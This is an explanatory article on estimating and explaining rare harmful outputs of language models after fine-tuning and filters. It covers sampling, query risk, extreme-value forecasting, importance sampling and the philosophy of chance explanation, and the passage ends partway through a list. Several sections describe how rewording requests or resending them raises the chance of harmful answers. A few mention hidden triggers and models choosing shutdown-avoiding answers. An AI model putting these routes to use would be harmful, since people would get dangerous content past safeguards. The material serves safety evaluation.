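# Explaining rare harmful outputs from AI models after mitigations have made them less likely

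## What makes a harmful output rare, and what do mitigations change?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, produce text by a partly random process. A model can give two different answers to the same question, and occasionally one of them is harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to a person in danger. Developers try to make such outputs less likely through measures called mitigations. They train the model further on what counts as a good answer (fine-tuning), put standing instructions in front of the user's request, and run separate programs (filters) that block bad requests and answers. Mitigations can make a harmful output very rare but seldom make it impossible, and popular models receive so many queries that even rare outputs occur regularly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues,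 2026) gives the example of a harmful output with a probability of one in a million, which occurs once a day on average if the model receives a million queries a day.

When a model produces a rare harmful output despite mitigations, the developer might say that it was chance, that a mitigation failed, or that a few such outputs were expected even with the mitigations working. Philosophers who study the explanation of chance events, statisticians of rare events, accident investigators and regulators have all worked on parts of the problem of explaining such outputs. To judge any of their answers, we need to know what "one in a million" refers to in a language model and which part of the system each mitigation acts on.

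### From scores to an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model writes one token at a time. A neural network takes in the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. Chatzi and colleagues treat the drawn token as a function of two separate inputs, the probabilities and a set of noise values. The noise comes from a random number generator, a program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long series of numbers that look random, and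 that produces the same series whenever it is given the same seed.

The network actually computes a score for each token, and a formula called the softmax turns scores into probabilities. In the version that *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) sets out, with τ for the temperature:

P(token) = exp(score ÷ τ) ÷ [the sum of exp(score ÷ τ) over all tokens]

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. Suppose the next token can be only one of two, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer, and the harmful one has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at temperature 1. That probability falls to about 1 in a million at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 3% at temperature 2.

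*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times per model, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 runs. Higher temperatures made the labels less stable, yet full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, 1.0, perhaps because the text became less coherent. Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is unclear what counts as harm. None of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below Larsen's threshold for stability.

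At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), which in theory removes chance but in practice often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports giving a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because of server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. When the order of addition was fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

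On an ordinary public service, the noise that affects an answer includes how busy the server was, so a developer who has stored only the seed may be unable to reproduce the answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving mode that repeats an answer exactly from its seed, even at temperatures above 0, but runs about a third slower on average. Developers cannot always lower the temperature instead. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page on an Anthropic model launched in September 2026, customers must leave the temperature at 1.0.

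### Why the probability is seldom zero

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(answer | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × … × P(last token | input, all earlier tokens)

The probability of an exact text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is tiny for a long text. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 4 in 100 billion billion. Nearly everything a model writes is that improbable as an exact text, including the harmless answers, so the improbability of one particular wording is not evidence of harm. A mitigation makes a class of answers rare. The probability of that class is the sum of the probabilities of every text that a judge, meaning the person or program applying the standard of harm, would count as harmful.

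Under the softmax, that sum practically never reaches zero. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every token keeps some probability, and so does every string of tokens. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, with no trickery in the wording, to five open models that their makers had fine-tuned for safety. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random draws per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Some of the increase may be judging error, though probably not all of it, because the judge was also a model, and even one that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag about one per request over that many draws.

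Many services set some probabilities to zero by truncated sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens at each step. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one (*Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding*, 2025). The usual implementation applies the temperature before truncating, so a higher temperature also keeps more tokens (*Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, 2026). Truncation is meant to keep the text sensible. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below some threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a non-zero "true" probability. This means that the token could occur there in the language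 the model imitates, a condition that a harmful continuation can easily meet.

Truncation also acts on single tokens, but whether an answer is harmful depends on the whole sequence. In the two-token case with p set to 0.99, the refusal token has a probability of 0.999, so it fills the permitted set by itself and the harmful token's probability drops to exactly zero. But a model can also reach a harmful answer through 20 successive choices, each an even toss between two unremarkable tokens. That sequence has a probability of about one in a million, and truncation at 0.99 removes none of its tokens. Greedy decoding leaves only one possible answer to each input. If that answer is harmful, the model will produce it nearly every time someone sends that input.

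### What each mitigation acts on

Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests of one sensitive kind every month. Before any mitigation, its model answers 1 in 1,000 of them harmfully, or 10,000 a month.

Fine-tuning alters the network's parameters and with them the probabilities it assigns. In one common form, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and the training makes well-rewarded answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the ideal result of this procedure:

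new P(answer) = original P(answer) × exp(reward) ÷ Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, and the reward is in units that account for the penalty's strength. If every harmful answer scored 4.6 points below every harmless one, the assistant's rate of harmful answers would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, because exp(−4.6) is about 0.01. Another 2.3 points would cut the rate by another factor of ten, but no finite difference in reward would reduce it to zero.

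Real training falls short of this ideal because reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer during training. As bad answers get rarer, the model produces fewer of them to correct. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents this explanation and tests it on a very small model with the single prompt "This man is a" and answers of at most two tokens, a setting small enough to compute the total probability of listed bad words exactly. Standard methods cut that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A method that trains a second model to find bad answers, so that training can keep suppressing them, brought it much lower with almost the same average reward. Larger tests, on models of up to a billion parameters,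 gave similar results. If the explanation also holds for large commercial models, which these experiments don't show, the harmful answers that survive fine-tuning will tend to be of kinds that rarely came up in training.

Instructions change the input and leave the parameters as they are. The network computes its probabilities from the instructions plus the request, and these can differ greatly from its probabilities for the request alone. To measure how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the riskiest paraphrase, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the probability was 28%. This example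 does not measure the effect of a developer's safety instructions, because the changes were to the user's words and it is the worst of 25 paraphrases. But it suggests that an instruction could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, and that a slightly different request could undo the improvement.

A filter doesn't change the model's parameters or, usually, the text the model sees. It leaves the model's output distribution unchanged and either withholds some outputs or declines a request before the model answers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a current example, in which classifiers for biology and cybersecurity run alongside the model and a declined request returns a refusal naming the policy area. A filter can make particular outputs impossible to receive, such as any text containing a given string, but harmful answers can be worded in too many ways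 for this to cover them all. A stricter filter also generally blocks more harmless work.

In the example, fine-tuning reduces the assistant's rate of harmful answers to 1 in 100,000, and a filter then stops 90% of those. The filter doesn't change how often the model writes a harmful answer, but it reduces how often users receive one to 1 time in a million.

| Stage | Probability that a user receives a harmful output | Expected number per month |
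|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| After fine-tuning | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| After fine-tuning and filter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

### One request and all requests

All the probabilities in the table are averages over the 10 million requests, and no single request need have any of them. The probability for one fixed input is its query risk. With c for the input and x for an output that the model draws in response, Angell and colleagues define it as

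Q(c) = P(the judge counts x as harmful, given c)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the same quantity under the name elicitation probability. The average risk R weights each input's query risk by its share of the traffic:

R = the sum over all inputs c of [share of requests that are c] × Q(c)

A filter lets through a share m of harmful outputs, so the risk to users is R × m. For the assistant, that is 1/100,000 × 0.1, or one in a million. The 0.1 is also an average, taken over the harmful outputs that this fine-tuned model writes for these users. A filter that stopped 90% of the untreated model's harmful outputs might stop a smaller share of the fine-tuned model's if fine-tuning and the filter miss the same kinds of harmful output.

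The same average risk can come from very different spreads of risk across queries. The fine-tuned model's 100 harmful answers a month could come from 10 million requests that each carry a query risk of 1 in 100,000, or from 1,000 requests with some odd turn of phrase that each carry a query risk of 10%, while the rest carry practically none. Jones and colleagues, who aim to forecast failures in large deployments from small tests, report that the risk is often concentrated in the few queries with the highest probabilities. The two cases need different fixes, and a developer can't tell them apart from the monthly count alone.

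### What there is to explain

Suppose the assistant, with both mitigations in place, gives ten harmful answers in March, and one of them reaches a newspaper. The developer may have to explain why this person received that answer on that day. The relevant facts are specific to that exchange, such as the wording of the request, its query risk, the tokens the sampler drew and what the filter did with the result.

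The details of the newspaper's case hardly matter in explaining why the assistant gave any harmful answer at all in March. With 10 million requests and an average risk of 1 in a million, it would be expected to give about 10 harmful answers that month, so it would very probably have given some even if that user had stayed offline.

A regulator is more likely to ask why the rate is 1 in a million rather than higher or lower. Answering that means comparing the rate with what it would be under different training, instructions, filtering or a different mix of requests. In the example, the rate would be a thousand times higher without the fine-tuning and the filter.

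## How often will a model sampled millions of times still produce harm?

If each request has the same probability p of producing a harmful output, n requests produce an average of n × p harmful outputs. For the assistant with both mitigations in place, that average is 10 a month.

The chance of at least one harmful output takes another step. A single request passes harmlessly with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent, the probability that all n pass harmlessly is (1 − p)^n, so

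P(at least one harmful output) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p this is almost exactly 1 − exp(−np), which means that only the expected count matters. For the assistant it gives:

| Period | Requests | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 13,900 | 0.014 | 1.4% |
| One day | 333,000 | 0.33 | 28% |
| Three days | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| One month | 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

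If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output, it will produce an average of one harmful output a day. About 37% of days will have none, and about 26% will have two or more. For a harm so serious that even one case a month would be unacceptable, this risk is far too high. Reducing the monthly chance of any harmful output to 1% would require a risk of about 1 in 3 billion per query, roughly 3,000 times lower.

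The expected count is right even when harmful outputs come in bursts, but the estimated chance of at least one is reliable only if requests are independent. Suppose all the assistant's harmful outputs come from one business customer, whose software sends badly worded requests in one month out of ten and causes 100 harmful outputs that month. The average is still 10 a month, but nine months out of ten have none.

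### Requests that differ in risk

When query risk varies between requests, the expected count is the sum of the query risks, and the chance of at least one harmful output becomes a product over the individual requests. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk:

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − Q(c₁)) × (1 − Q(c₂)) × … × (1 − Q(cₙ))

If Q is meant to describe what users receive, it should count only the harmful outputs that get past the filter. A thousand requests, each with a query risk of 1 in 1,000, have an aggregate risk of 63%, although a tester who tried any one of them a few times would probably conclude that it was safe. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high probability of producing a harmful output.

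The spread of risk across requests also affects what a tester is likely to find. Without its filter, the fine-tuned model gives 100 harmful answers a month. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from the traffic and samples 100 answers to each. The expected number of harmful answers is one, whether the risk is spread evenly or is concentrated in 1,000 oddly phrased requests with a query risk of 10%. If the risk is spread evenly, the tester has a 63% chance of finding at least one harmful answer. If it is concentrated, about 90% of such tests include none of the odd requests and find practically nothing, even if the tester samples many more answers to each request. The developer then has to estimate the risk of the worst queries from a test that doesn't include them.

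### Forecasting the worst queries

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict things like record floods, offers a way to do this. The method of Jones and colleagues starts by measuring the query risk p of each test query. It then converts each probability to a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 1,000 has −1.93 and 1 in 10 has −0.83. Next, the method ranks the queries. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

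log(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

For a deployment of n queries, the worst one should lie at about the top 1/n. Putting 1/n into the line and solving for s gives

s = −(log n + b) ÷ a

and p = exp(−exp(−s)) turns the score back into a probability.

Suppose the line puts the top 1 in 100 queries at a score of −2.2 and the top 1 in 1,000 at −1.9, or probabilities of about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 800. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.3 to the highest score. The worst of 100,000 queries should score about −1.3, a probability of 2.5%, and the worst of 10 million about −0.7, or 13%. A developer whose riskiest test query failed 1 time in 800 would expect the assistant's monthly traffic to include a query that fails about 1 time in 8.

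The method assumes that the line is straight. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with how regularly language models improve as training grows. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

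The researchers' main test was about misuse. A Claude model trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to draw out information about making or handling the substance. Sampling enough answers would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which takes a single run of the network. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and compared them with the highest probability they found in larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both.

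Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

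To forecast aggregate risk, the researchers drew query risks at random from the measured distribution, using the fitted line for the highest risks, and put them into the product formula. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

A smaller experiment measured something closer to real harm. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries per setting and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term for the substance. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, perhaps partly because the probabilities were larger and left less room for error by this measure. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to pick power-seeking or shutdown-avoiding answers to multiple-choice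 questions. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average.

Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a forecast can change a good deal with the choice of test queries. The tests of worst-query forecasts also stopped at 90,000 queries, and a forecast from 1,000 test queries to the assistant's 10 million would extend the line to about a hundred times that number. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such forecasts more reliable by changing how agents are trained. It splits training tasks into a small set and a large one, and trains agents so that their behavior on the small set predicts the worst case in the large one. Predictable failures are useful to a developer, but they aren't necessarily rarer or milder.

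### Estimating the risk of one query

All these forecasts need query risks, and measuring low ones takes many answers per request. Angell and colleagues found with all five of their models that sampling a single answer per request misses most of them. The table gives the share of the 313 harmful requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer per request | 10,000 random answers per request |
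|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the last column if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful. By the formula for at least one failure, a request with a query risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, so a model can have a high figure there and still refuse almost every time. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 answers it responded harmfully to more.

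The last column took about 3 million answers per model, and a judge had to score each one. Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate a rare event with fewer samples. The tester draws answers from a different model that produces the event often, then gives each answer a weight to correct for the switch. Angell and colleagues use a deliberately unsafe version of the target model, altered so that it refuses less often. With k answers x₁ to xₖ from the unsafe version, and h(x) equal to 1 if the judge counts x as harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

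Estimated Q(c) = (1/k) × the sum over all xᵢ of [P_target(xᵢ | c) ÷ P_unsafe(xᵢ | c)] × h(xᵢ)

Suppose the target model answers a request harmfully 1 time in 10,000. A tester who draws 500 answers from it will see no harmful answer about 95% of the time, and will then estimate the risk at zero. Now suppose the tester draws the 500 answers from an unsafe version of the model instead. This version answers harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from it as from the target. About 250 of the answers will be harmful, and the tester gives each a weight of 1/5,000 to correct for that difference. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which matches the target model's true rate.

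The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many runs, but a single run can be far off. Suppose half of the target's harmful probability lies in a kind of answer that the unsafe version writes only 1 time in 1,000. In about 61% of runs of 500 draws, that kind never appears and the estimate is near half the true value. In the other runs, it appears at least once, with a huge weight, and the estimate is at least 50% too high. The unsafe version therefore has to be harmful in the same ways as the target. Angell and colleagues use a tenth of the requests to choose, from many candidate versions, one whose estimates vary little.

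The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct draws had produced nothing harmful, so it is weak evidence of the method's accuracy at much smaller probabilities. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a query risk of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling in practice.

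Estimates that need less compute also made the paraphrasing experiment possible. In that experiment, harmless rewording often changed query risk by several orders of magnitude. The researchers checked the pattern by directly sampling 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the riskiest paraphrases. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who measures the query risk of one wording therefore learns little about the risk when the next user words the same request differently.

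Measuring many wordings helps. If F(t) is the share of test queries with a query risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

P(worst query risk > t) = 1 − F(t)^n

If 1% of test queries have a query risk above 10%, for example, 300 new queries from the same source will include at least one such query 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues tested this formula on 7,725 paraphrases. They used 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the rest, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups.

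The method needs the target model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the results. The experiments covered only single questions to models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. Other work in 2026 also addresses the problem of a fixed input with a random output. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework for estimating and exploring rare outputs, on the grounds that behavior nobody saw in development can become common at the scale of deployment.

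### Rare inputs with a fixed output

Chance can also come from the input. At temperature 0, ignoring rounding differences that arise when a server is busy, each input always produces the same output, so the risk of each query is either 0 or 1. The overall risk is then the share of inputs that trigger the harmful output. Wu and Hilton (2024) study this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using very small models with one, two or four layers. They draw each input's tokens independently from one of eight artificial distributions, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. They choose a single token to stand in for the harmful output and estimate how often the model will rank it first.

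Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities of the target tokens, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. With so few runs, direct sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, and it is impossible to tell from a zero whether the true probability is 1 in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller than that.

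Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling works as it does for outputs, except that the tester draws inputs that are unusually likely to trigger the target token and weights them to correct for this. In activation extrapolation, the tester records the network's internal numbers, called activations, on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from their distribution to the rare cases. The better version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

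Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both approaches beat direct sampling. But importance sampling only works if the search finds inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. A search would fail, but the probability of any given output is easy to work out by treating the hash as random. A model with a well-hidden trigger for harmful behavior might pose a similar problem. This is one reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't need to find an example.

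Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work on the same test problems and show how often the search fails. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling frequently found no triggering input at all and its estimate collapsed to zero. Their alternative is multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. With a score s that measures how close a case is to the event, and rising thresholds L₁ to L_K,

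P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

The procedure starts with a set of random cases and discards those below a first threshold. It then copies the survivors and changes the copies slightly, rejecting any change that takes a case back below the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. If each level keeps a tenth of the cases, nine levels are enough to reach an event with a probability of 1 in a billion. With 1,000 cases per level, this takes thousands of evaluations instead of billions.

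Parulekar and Liu apply the procedure to activations, which they can change by small amounts, instead of text. This greatly reduces the number of zero estimates. It also introduces a source of error, since some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type.

Whether their method is better than the earlier ones depends on what a low guess costs. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates with a formula in which p is the true probability and q the estimate:

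loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer with a real model wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. When the loss penalized both about equally, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate.

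A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to release a model might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate the failure's probability. But that method could waste a lot of effort on false alarms if the developer is deciding which of 50 possible failures to investigate first. The evidence for choosing between the methods comes from tiny models, single tokens and artificial inputs, and Parulekar and Liu warn against treating their estimates as a safety certificate.

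Estimates of zero are also a problem when the input is fixed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on one prompt, where direct sampling gave a probability of about 9 in 100,000 for the rare event. One established method returned zero in 7.5% of runs, and its estimates were 70% too high on average. Most versions of weighted ensemble sampling, which is related to multilevel splitting, never returned zero, but their average estimates ranged from 5 to 12 in 100,000.

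### Which requests will arrive

Multilevel splitting can also work on commercial models that outsiders can only query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model writes extremely long or repetitive responses, whose main harm is wasted computing. The test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting started with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses ran past 878 tokens. Among variants of the prompts that produced those responses, the longest tenth ran past 1,719 tokens, and in the next round past 8,118. In the last round, about a third reached the target of 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the shares (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives an estimate that about 1 in 3,000 responses to random prompts would be that long. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations.

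That figure applies only to the kind of prompts Eshra and colleagues used, which were short strings of tokens generated from random numbers with the help of a second, small model. When they changed the small model, which also changed the mix of prompts, some estimates changed by a factor of up to about 100. One Nvidia model overran on 54.5% of prompts from one source and 0.9% from another. They present their results as a common standard for comparing models and say explicitly that these are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

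*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to get closer to real traffic by running a new model on conversations like those users have with deployed models, then checking its responses for misbehavior. The estimates were informative about the rates OpenAI later saw in use, and more accurate than estimates from conversations picked for being difficult. But the approach still relies on direct sampling, so it loses precision when the behavior is very rare, as Eshra and colleagues point out. A developer who wants the rate of a one-in-a-million failure in real traffic currently has to choose between realistic inputs and methods that can estimate such small probabilities.

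Realistic inputs also go out of date, and none of these methods predicts a change in who uses the model or what they use it for. Suppose the assistant's risk comes from the 1,000 oddly phrased requests a month. If the phrasing spreads online and 10,000 people use it next month, the expected number of harmful outputs that users receive rises from 10 to 100, even though the model and filter haven't changed. People who want harmful answers also adapt. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, and rewording the request between attempts may raise that chance.

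Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source, and they acknowledge that adaptive attackers and new uses would break this assumption. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating risk over a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input that might arrive. This could show that a catastrophic response is possible, but not how often one would occur in next month's traffic. Risk is also harder to estimate for conversations and agents, because what the user or the outside world does next depends on what the model has just done. Angell and colleagues propose using a simulated user, but the accuracy of the estimate would then be limited by how realistic that user is.

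Jones and colleagues also propose repeating the forecast on live traffic, so that it reflects the queries people are currently sending. This would catch a gradual change in use fairly early, but it can't predict a sudden one, because a new kind of request affects the forecast only after it arrives.

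## Can a single improbable output be explained?

A forecast of ten harmful answers a month doesn't explain why one particular user received one. Suppose the exact request in the newspaper's case had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer that reached the user, and it did. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether anyone can explain such an event, mostly using examples such as coin tosses, diseases and radioactive atoms. They disagree about whether "it was chance" counts as an explanation.

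### Does an explanation have to make the event probable?

Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, held that it does. For Hempel, an explanation is an argument showing that we could have expected the event. When the law behind it is statistical, the argument has this form:

The probability that an F is a G is r.
This case is an F.
So, with probability r, this case is a G.

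For instance, a patient recovers from a streptococcus infection because the patient took penicillin and almost everyone who takes it recovers. The argument explains the recovery only if r, the probability of recovering after taking penicillin, is close to 1, though Hempel set no exact threshold. By this standard, the developer could have explained a harmless answer to the newspaper's request, because that outcome had a probability of 999,999 in a million, but nobody could explain the harmful answer that the newspaper received.

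In *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, Railton (1978) illustrates an awkward consequence of Hempel's account with a random wheel that has 99 red stops and one black one. Under that account, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped at any particular red stop, even though it has to stop at one of them to stop on red. The problem is worse for language models, because nearly every exact text they write is extremely improbable. We could explain why an answer was harmless, but not why it had its exact wording.

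A high probability isn't enough to explain an output either. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, describes a man who takes vitamin C and gets over a cold within a week. Almost everyone recovers in that time with or without vitamin C, so the vitamin doesn't explain his recovery. Similarly, a developer can't credit a new warning on the chat page for harmless answers if harmful ones were just as rare before.

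Salmon concluded that facts explain an event only if they affect its probability, whether the resulting probability is high or low. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that we understand a chance event once we know that the process is random and what law it follows. If ten tosses of a fair coin all land tails, there is nothing more to know about why. On this view, the developer explains the harmful answer by describing the model, the request and the sampling, and giving the answer's probability of one in a million. The same facts would have explained a refusal equally well.

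Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, rejects this view because it implies that the same facts would explain the harmful answer and the refusal equally well, in which case, he argues, they explain neither. We ask for an explanation when something happened that, for all we know, need not have happened. A sufficient cause rules out the possibility that it wouldn't happen, and a merely probable cause makes that possibility smaller, so a higher probability explains better. When the probability is below one half, the facts make the opposite outcome more likely. The coin's fairness therefore explains why the ten tosses weren't all heads, but not why they were all tails.

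Mellor does allow a weaker sense in which a fact helps to explain an event by raising its probability, as smoking helps to explain a case of lung cancer even though most smokers never get the disease. If an odd phrase in a request raised the probability of a harmful answer from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, it would help to explain the answer in this sense. The complete set of facts would still fall far short of explaining it. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a later history of the debate, objected that measuring how far a set of facts necessitates an event requires first weighting the possibilities, and that any choice of weights is arbitrary. This objection has less force for a language model, because the software computes the weights.

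Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, accepts that improbable events can be explained, but argues from the practice of physicists that their explanations are weaker. Statistical mechanics, the theory of large numbers of particles, makes it overwhelmingly probable that a gas released into a box will spread through it, and this spreading counts as evidence for the theory. Strevens reasons that if the theory explained improbable outcomes equally well, a gas that stayed in one corner would be equally good evidence for it, which is absurd. Hayley Clatterbuck, who sides with Salmon, replied with an example from genetics. In a simple model of eye color, two brown-eyed parents who both carry the gene for blue eyes have a 25% chance of having a blue-eyed child, and biologists don't count that low probability against the theory.

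This reading of Strevens and Clatterbuck comes from Woodward's *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* (2025). Woodward thinks both confuse explanation with evidence. Statistical tests show whether a probability is accurate, and they don't depend on how well it would explain any one outcome. The difference between explanation and evidence matters in practice to developers, because the harmful answer is no evidence that its chance was one in a million. The answer was 10,000 times as likely to occur if the true chance for that request was 1%.

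### What does the chance explain?

Railton agreed with Jeffrey that improbable events are as explicable as probable ones, and set out what an explanation of one should contain:

1. A theory of the mechanism, from which we derive a law that everything of a certain kind has probability p of producing the event.
2. The fact that this case was of that kind.
3. The conclusion that this case had probability p.
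4. A note, in parentheses, that the event occurred.

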